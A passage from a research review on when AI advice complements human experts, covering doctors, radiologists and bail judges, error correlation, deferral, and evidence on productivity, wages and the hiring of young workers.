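| 0 | 50% | 1.4 weeks |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.7 weeks |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.9 weeks |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0 weeks |

Averaging a doctor's estimate with that of an equally accurate adviser halves the error variance if their errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth if the correlation between their errors is 0.8.

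When one estimate is much better than the other, a simple average of the two can be less accurate than the better estimate alone. If the model's error variance is 1 and the doctor's is 4, and their errors are uncorrelated, the average has an error variance of 1.25. Giving the model's estimate four times the weight of hers lowers the variance to 0.8. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 or more, giving her estimate any positive weight would not help. The more accurate a model becomes, the less correlated a person's errors must be with the model's for her estimate to be worth adding.

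### Why copying people tends to raise the correlation

Suppose a doctor's estimates have an error variance of 4, half from error she shares with other doctors and half from noise. A model trained to give the typical estimate of thousands of doctors removes the noise, so its error variance is 2. The correlation between its errors and hers is about 0.71.

| Estimate | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 4 |
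| Average of the doctor and the copy | 2.5 |
| Copy alone | 2 |

The copy is a useful adviser in this example because the doctor improves by moving towards its estimate. But she would do best to adopt its estimate outright, since her differences from other doctors are all noise. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the copy helps the doctor but the pair does no better than the copy alone. The pair could beat the copy only if she also had information the copy lacked, such as a patient's remark about when the cough began.

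A model trained on how long coughs actually lasted might be no more accurate than the copy and still be a better adviser. If its error variance were also 2 but its errors were unrelated to the doctor's, she could average the two estimates, giving the model's twice the weight of her own, and the result would have an error variance of 1.33.

Real models will fall between these extremes. Training on outcomes can't make the correlation zero if some events are unforeseeable. If a patient catches a cold in week five, the doctor and the model will both have guessed too low. A model that imitates doctors poorly makes mistakes that no doctor would make, which lowers the correlation but also makes its advice less accurate.

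### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the doctor has given each estimate the ideal weight. Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of advice equals its marginal value minus a penalty for using the advice badly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the advice makes her decisions worse.

They concentrate on *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating advice as independent of what you already know. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have asthma, and the notes raise her estimate to 70%. An AI reads the same notes and also reports 70%. Her estimate should stay at 70%, because the AI has added no evidence. If she treats its answer as separate evidence, she will arrive at about 84%.

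In their model, the human and the AI each see some of the clues in a common pool. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the two are equally accurate, the overlap equals the error correlation *r*, and combining the two estimates in the best way gives the formula above.

Amin and colleagues then work out how accurate the AI must be to help someone who ignores the overlap. They measure accuracy as *precision*, which is 1 divided by the error variance. The next table applies their results to a doctor whose own evidence is as informative as what she knew before seeing the patient, and gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the doctor's.

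| Overlap | Advice helps the doctor if the AI's precision is above | The AI alone is the best option if its precision is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With a 20% overlap, even a weak AI helps. With a 60% overlap, a very weak AI does harm, and the doctor and AI together are the best option only while the AI's precision is between 0.4 and 1.2 times the doctor's. With an 80% overlap, the pair is never the best option, because any AI precise enough to help the doctor does better alone.

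If AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option at every level of overlap. This result depends entirely on people failing to allow correctly for the overlap. Someone who allowed for it correctly could never do worse with the advice than without it.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap in a field stays roughly constant as models improve, provided the models keep drawing on the same sources. They don't compare training data, but their argument suggests that a bigger model trained on the same doctors' notes would be more accurate but no less redundant. Records of which patients recovered would be a new source. The paper's own model assumes that every clue is right on average, which leaves out false beliefs, so it probably understates the problem with an AI that has copied its user's misconceptions.

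### Advice of unknown quality

A doctor can easily find out how often a new model agrees with her, but she rarely knows how accurate it is on patients like hers. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone in her position can be sure that using the model will help.

They prove that she can guarantee an improvement if two conditions hold. The model's answers must have at least a known minimum relationship with the truth, and its errors must not be positively correlated with hers. She first works out what the model would normally answer, given her own estimate. If its actual answer is higher, she raises her estimate slightly, and if it is lower, she reduces it.

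If the model's errors are positively correlated with those of the person it advises, she is sure to gain only if the model is accurate enough, and her own estimate noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since she would be relying on the model to make up for her weakness at the task.

To see which situation is more common, the researchers compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One data set had 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, and the other had predictions about the results of 43 social science experiments. Human and model errors were positively correlated in both, at 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 for the experiments.

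The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how alike people and models are, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster err in the same direction. The forecasts were also surprisingly poor. The average squared error was 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Skilled forecasters might show a different pattern.

Byun and Wilder then tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to correct likely human mistakes. The correlation between the model's errors and people's turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and task, when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. These instructions raised the model's squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but lowered the error of its predictions combined with people's from 0.0051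 to 0.0049. This shows that a less accurate model can be a more useful adviser, although the gain here was tiny.

### Radiologists with an AI assistant

People often fail to benefit from advice that contains new information. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited in *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), found that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two alone. A team may still outperform both the human and the AI on a particular task, but nobody should assume that it will.

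*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps to explain why. It asked 227 professional radiologists to judge how likely patients were to have various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays with labels drawn from radiologists' reports, so it was largely an imitator. It had no access to clinical histories.

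The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. But this did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that an ideal combination of an AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than the AI alone, even though the AI was trained largely on radiologists' opinions. They measured accuracy by the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it. The AI scored 0.85, and the combination would have scored 0.88. The gain may have come from the clinical history, which the radiologists in this comparison had seen.

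The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence although both were based on the same X-ray. Giving good advice too little weight would not by itself make a radiologist worse off, because she would still move in the right direction. But if she counts the same evidence twice, she can move past the right answer.

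The researchers judged everyone against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. CheXpert may share some of the specialists' errors, in which case its score is too high. The main results held when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways, but all the main alternatives also relied on radiologists' opinions.

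Experience may change how people use advice, though not necessarily for the better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patients' death rates hardly changed, which is reassuring about safety but doesn't show which explanation is right.

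Some of the radiologists still rejected half of the AI's flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Follow-up scans are of limited help in deciding who was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

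### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Court records make it easier to tell whether people add anything. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention, and the judges could overrule it. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, and counted how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. As in the New York study, they used the more lenient judges' results to account for the defendants who were detained.

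Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. Overall, the judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Among the people they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. But the other 10% did better than the algorithm, so complementarity was possible.

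The researchers also built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. They built one for "low-skill" judges, who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm, and another for the rest, whom they called "high-skill". Although the judges themselves differed greatly, the two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm.

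- Low-skill judges did worse than the model of their decisions. Their misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and only 0.7 points of this came from habits that the model reproduced. The rest was mostly noise, which a copy would remove.
- High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions. Their misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and a copy would have lost that advantage, which apparently came from private information.

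A copy would therefore be a good adviser to most of these judges but a poor one to the best. Luck could explain part of the difference, because the researchers grouped the judges by their results. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

In a survey, the high-skill judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider. Low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Low-skill judges also became stricter after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next few shifts, while the rate for high-skill judges hardly changed.

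Of these studies, this one comes closest to varying the source of the training data, because it compares the same judges with a risk score meant to predict misconduct and with a model of their own choices. But the judges saw only the risk score, so we don't know how they would have used advice from the model of their choices. The two radiology studies each used one AI trained on experts' readings, and the language models in Byun and Wilder had learned from a mixture of sources, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether copying makes an AI a worse adviser.

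A direct test would randomly assign judges to receive recommendations either from a model trained on past judges' decisions or from one trained on which defendants returned to court. Researchers could then compare how much each kind of advice improved the judges' results.

### Why people often waste good advice

To use advice well, a person has to know how often the adviser is right, how often she is right herself, and when the two of them tend to make the same mistakes. Without follow-up records, a doctor who overrules a model can't learn any of this from experience.

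Advice can also affect decisions without changing what anyone believes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with judges finding it safer to release someone when they can point to the algorithm if things go wrong. Judges who followed recommendations for that reason would follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

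Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists 50 practice examples and information about the AI's accuracy, but the mistakes persisted. Better training for people who use AI might still help. Other researchers have tried changing how the system divides the work or what the AI tells people.

### Testing whether the expert has anything to add

An organisation can check whether its experts have information that a model lacks. Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 60% chance of recovering within eight weeks. Before seeing that figure, a doctor picks the 100 she is more hopeful about. If 70% of her hopeful group recover and only 50% of the others do, her judgement reflects information that the model's prediction doesn't. If 60% of each group recover, her opinion adds nothing to the model's prediction for these patients.

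Amin and colleagues describe a method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah that uses this idea. It searches for groups of cases that either the human or the AI can't tell apart, and uses the other's judgement to separate them. It needs records that contain the human's judgement, the AI's prediction and the right answer for the same cases. Amin and colleagues also cite a result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, without such records, no method of combining human and AI judgements can guarantee an improvement except under restrictive conditions.

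The radiologists passed a test of this kind. Among patients with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities to those whom the five specialists judged to have the condition.

### Giving each case to one or the other

If people are bad at combining a system's advice with their own judgement, the system can instead decide some cases itself and pass the others to a person. Training a system to do this is called *learning to defer*. The invented figures below show how it can work even if the doctor is less accurate overall than the system.

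| Who decides | 70 cases where the model is confident | 30 cases where it is not | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% right | 60% right | 84.5% right |
| Doctor | 80% right | 80% right | 80% right |
| Model if confident, otherwise doctor | 95% right | 80% right | 90.5% right |

Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of division would suit the radiologists in their experiment. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, a radiologist with AI assistance would have been the best choice for many more patients. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have also argued for a clear separation of roles in radiology.

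Deferral works less well if the model has learned only from people's choices. Such a model is unsure mainly where doctors disagree, so it would refer to doctors the cases in which a typical doctor is least reliable. Where doctors agree on the wrong treatment, it would be confident and decide the case itself. Deferral could still do some good, because a doctor who examines a difficult patient may learn something that isn't in the notes.

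### Training a model on what people miss

Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what humans miss instead of what they already know. Guo and colleagues have built a system that does this. It starts with an existing recommendation, such as a risk score from an X-ray, and a longer text, such as a radiologist's report. They train a language model to pick out findings from the text that would improve on the recommendation. They reward the model according to how much the findings increase the accuracy of the best possible decision, so it gets no reward for repeating what the recommendation already reflects.

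In the test, 232 people judged whether conversations with a language model were toxic. Everyone saw a rating from one demographic group of annotators and had extra help with most of the conversations.

| Extra help | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the rating | 48.0% |
| A direct prediction from another model | 48.2% |
| Findings chosen to complement the rating | 60.9% |

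The direct prediction contained the most useful information in theory, but it didn't help people at all. People can check a finding in the conversation, while a prediction is only another opinion to weigh. Guo and colleagues also showed findings about heart problems to two physicians, who considered most of them relevant. One noticed that the system had missed a patient's history of heart trouble.

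Developers can reward a model for pointing out what people miss only if they know when people were wrong. In the heart task, blood tests supplied the answer. In the toxicity task, the majority vote of all the annotators counted as the right answer, so the model learned what one group missed compared with everybody else. A developer who had only doctors' notes could use the same method to train a model to remind one doctor of what most others would have noticed. To train it to point out something that nearly all doctors overlook, the developer would need records of which patients recovered.

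## What does this mean for workers' productivity, pay and expertise?

Unlike most clinics, customer-support companies store the text of each conversation and often log whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a large American software company that gave its support staff an AI assistant trained on such records. Their data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

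### Copying the best conversations

The assistant's developers started with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained it further on past conversations labelled with their results, and gave extra weight to conversations handled by the company's top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average.

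The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. (An earlier version of the study put the gain at 14%, which Acemoglu halved to estimate savings on hard tasks.) The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed overall, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

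Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant was passing on the better agents' methods. The similarity between what weak and strong agents wrote rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. Some of this was learning that lasted without the assistant. When it broke down, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates from them are rough.

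### Why the best agents gained so little

The assistant's developers used records of outcomes to choose which conversations it would imitate, which solves Acemoglu's problem of not knowing who is best. But a model trained on the best chats still learns mostly what good agents already do, such as asking two questions before suggesting a fix. Weak agents therefore get new ideas from the assistant, most of which the best agents already use.

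Training a model on many agents' chats can help even experienced staff with problems they seldom see. Chats about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. The workforce as a whole had handled the moderately rare problems often enough for the model to learn them, though a typical agent had seldom seen them. For the rarest problems, where the model had few examples, the reduction was 11%.

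The small fall in quality among the best agents may have happened because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of thinking of better replies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top support agents work.

Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. The researchers had no pay data, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's income and thought the assistant might have increased those bonuses. Any increase may not last, because companies often raise their targets when too many people reach them. The company could also have handled the same number of problems in about 12% fewer working hours. Whether it would employ fewer agents depends on whether better support leads customers to ask for more of it.

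### Does a copy replace workers or help them?

Economists disagree about what happens to workers when AI can do roughly what an average professional does. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, fears that it will mostly replace them. He argues that AI that reproduces human abilities substitutes for workers and weakens their bargaining power, whereas AI that lets people do things they couldn't before makes their work more valuable, because employers still need them.

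Brynjolfsson's argument is partly about who owns knowledge. A hospital that needs a doctor's judgement has to keep paying her, because the judgement is in her head. Once a model can reproduce it, the model's owner can sell it without her. Brynjolfsson also thinks that copying human work creates less wealth in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had cheap pots and automated bloodletting, but nothing close to modern living standards, which depend mostly on goods and services invented since. He believes companies automate too much, partly because American law taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work.

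The argument is plausible, but whether a model copies people or learns from outcomes doesn't determine whether it replaces workers or helps them. The support assistant largely copied people, and it made novices much more productive. AlphaGo Zero learned from results and doesn't need a human partner, and a bail model trained on outcomes could replace judges altogether. How a model learned affects what it can do, but employers and governments decide whether to use it instead of people or alongside them.

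Whether a model learns from human behaviour or from outcomes probably has some effect on workers. A model that copies radiologists' grades provides a service hospitals already buy from radiologists, so it competes with radiologists on price. A model that finds painful knee damage the grades miss provides something new and could create more work for surgeons, though it might also leave radiologists with less to do.

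The MIT economist David Autor is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI could extend expertise to more workers. According to the academic version, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, workers with suitable knowledge of their own could take on some of the high-stakes decisions now reserved for elite experts, such as doctors.

If a nurse chooses the right treatment for a cough 50% of the time and the average doctor does so 70% of the time, a model that only matches the average doctor could add up to 20 percentage points to the nurse's success rate, even if the doctor would learn nothing from it. Acemoglu's premise that workers will gain few new insights from a model that imitates people is therefore most plausible for workers who are already about average. The customer-support study is evidence for this, because the least skilled agents gained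 the most.

The MIT Stone Center stresses that Autor is describing a possibility, not a forecast. The nurse would need enough training to notice when the model's advice doesn't fit a patient, and the law would have to let her prescribe. Both accounts could also be true of the same clinic. Nurses might do more skilled work and patients might pay less, while doctors might lose some of the extra pay they get for knowing how to treat a cough.

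### Which tasks does AI remove from a job?

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect on pay depends on which of a worker's tasks a machine takes over. They assume that a job is a bundle of tasks and that each worker must be able to do all the tasks the machine doesn't. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, so wages fall and employment rises. If it takes over the easy tasks, the job requires more expertise on average, so wages rise but fewer people can do it.

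The main example compares two kinds of American clerk who lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that required specialist knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as checking prices, and kept counting and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
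| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. The same pattern appeared across 303 occupations, though Autor and Thompson accept that accounting clerks' jobs might instead have disappeared because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

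The theory implies that a family doctor's pay would rise if AI wrote her letters, because diagnosis would then fill more of her day. If AI made the diagnoses and left her to examine and reassure patients, more people could do the job and it would pay less. Earlier computers mostly took over routine work, but AI that imitates professional judgement can also take over the expert parts of a job, so it may lower pay in professions that earlier computers helped. However, the data end in 2018, before language models were widely used, and employers may reorganise jobs in ways the theory doesn't allow for.

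### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Total employment at the companies in the data had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

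Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The difference came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, since layoffs and resignations did not rise. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

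Two explanations could reconcile this with the customer-support study, in which novices gained the most. One is that an employer with a fixed amount of work needs fewer people when each gets more done, and finds it easier not to hire than to fire. The other is that AI supplies much of what a beginner would have contributed, so experienced staff may not need the beginner at all. The data can't show whether either is right.

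Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. In a separate comparison, employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on *codified* knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on *tacit* knowledge, which people acquire through practice. This is what one would expect if AI had learned mostly from text. But the pattern for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, so a poor market for graduates could also explain it.

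Critics have suggested several other causes of the main result. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune reported, and other researchers have pointed to remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each possible cause.

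| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, while education may explain half. It is hard to know whether to adjust for education, since AI's ability to reproduce what graduates learn may be why their jobs have suffered. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much more of the link with AI than it does in the payroll data.

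The timing is also ambiguous. Compared with employment in other jobs, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose sharply early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30 points, but about 13 of those points only reversed the earlier rise. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the survey figure could be due to chance. However, SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

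I think this is fairly good evidence that young people are having more trouble getting hired into jobs exposed to AI, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI's training data. They measure whether a language model could help with a task or how often people use one for it, and those models have learned from a mixture of human writing, ratings and automatic checks. To test the effect directly, researchers could give similar workplaces assistants trained on different records, then track hiring and pay at each workplace.

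### Experts as suppliers of training data

When an employer trains AI on its staff's work, the best workers not only help customers but also produce examples for the model. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that companies may need to reward people for those examples. One manager told them that skilled workers in some support centres already review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

The assistant could also leave later versions with fewer examples to learn from if the best agents write fewer original replies. These agents followed more of its suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The researchers saw no decline in original replies during their study, but the company had only recently introduced the assistant.

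AI developers also get examples from experts outside the workplace, such as the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria. Acemoglu's proposed market for expert data would expand this kind of work, but the pay is uncertain. One doctor's worked examples may be worth far more than the time she spent on them, because a developer can use them in millions of consultations. But if thousands of other doctors could supply similar examples, competition will probably keep the price low. Experts would have more bargaining power if their knowledge is rare, or if new drugs or laws in their field keep making old examples obsolete.

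Training AI on outcomes would change who can sell developers the data they need. In medicine, hospitals usually hold the follow-up records, so they might gain bargaining power at doctors' expense.

### What if people stop learning what AI copies?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how good advice could eventually destroy the knowledge it depends on. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as what causes coughs, and knowledge of the particular case. People acquire both through the same effort. A doctor who investigates a patient's puzzling cough also learns something about coughs that other doctors can use, but she doesn't consider that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

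AI that gives accurate advice about each patient makes her effort less necessary. Her decisions improve at first, but she contributes less to general knowledge. Suppose 100 doctors each add one finding a year to a shared stock, and a tenth of the stock goes out of date every year. The stock settles at 1,000 findings. If AI leads the doctors to do half as much investigating, it falls towards 500. With less general knowledge to help them interpret what they see, investigating becomes less rewarding, so they do even less of it and the stock shrinks further. (The figures are invented.)

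In the mathematical model, this can continue until no general knowledge is left. Whether it does depends on how readily people reduce their effort and how accurate the AI is. Above a certain accuracy, general knowledge always collapses in the long run, so making AI more accurate can eventually leave people worse off. This danger comes from AI that is very good at hard tasks, whereas in 2024 Acemoglu worried that AI would not be good enough at them to help much.

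Some evidence supports the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies which found that people became less active on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, after they began asking AI instead. But the support agents who kept working faster during AI outages had learned from AI, although they had learned existing methods and the theory is mainly about whether anyone produces new ones.

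In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its results about collapse. This is a reasonable criticism, since older doctors teach younger ones and may preserve knowledge that is no longer worth each person's effort to rediscover. But they can do this only if there are younger doctors to teach. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a separate model by Ide, in which companies that automate beginners' tasks slow long-run growth because fewer novices learn from experts. If the fall in hiring of young people lasts, this loss of training seems a more immediate danger than collapse.

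A related problem arises when AI learns from people whose beliefs it has already influenced. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a system that pools people's beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, no single way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of conditions. Systems trained on local or specialised data do better, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This supports Acemoglu's preference for models built for particular fields, although the result is also theoretical.

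The MIT Stone Center describes a drastic remedy for knowledge collapse: a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalised advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A theoretical model is a weak basis for such a policy, because less accurate medical advice would harm patients now. A gentler remedy is to improve how people share what they discover, which in the model always leaves them better off and makes collapse less likely.

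Acemoglu and colleagues find that some general knowledge survives if AI can produce new knowledge without human effort. Records of which patients recovered could help AI do this, because a model could keep learning from them even if doctors studied less. But it would learn only about treatments that someone was still willing to try, and someone would have to notice when a patient had an illness that the records didn't name.
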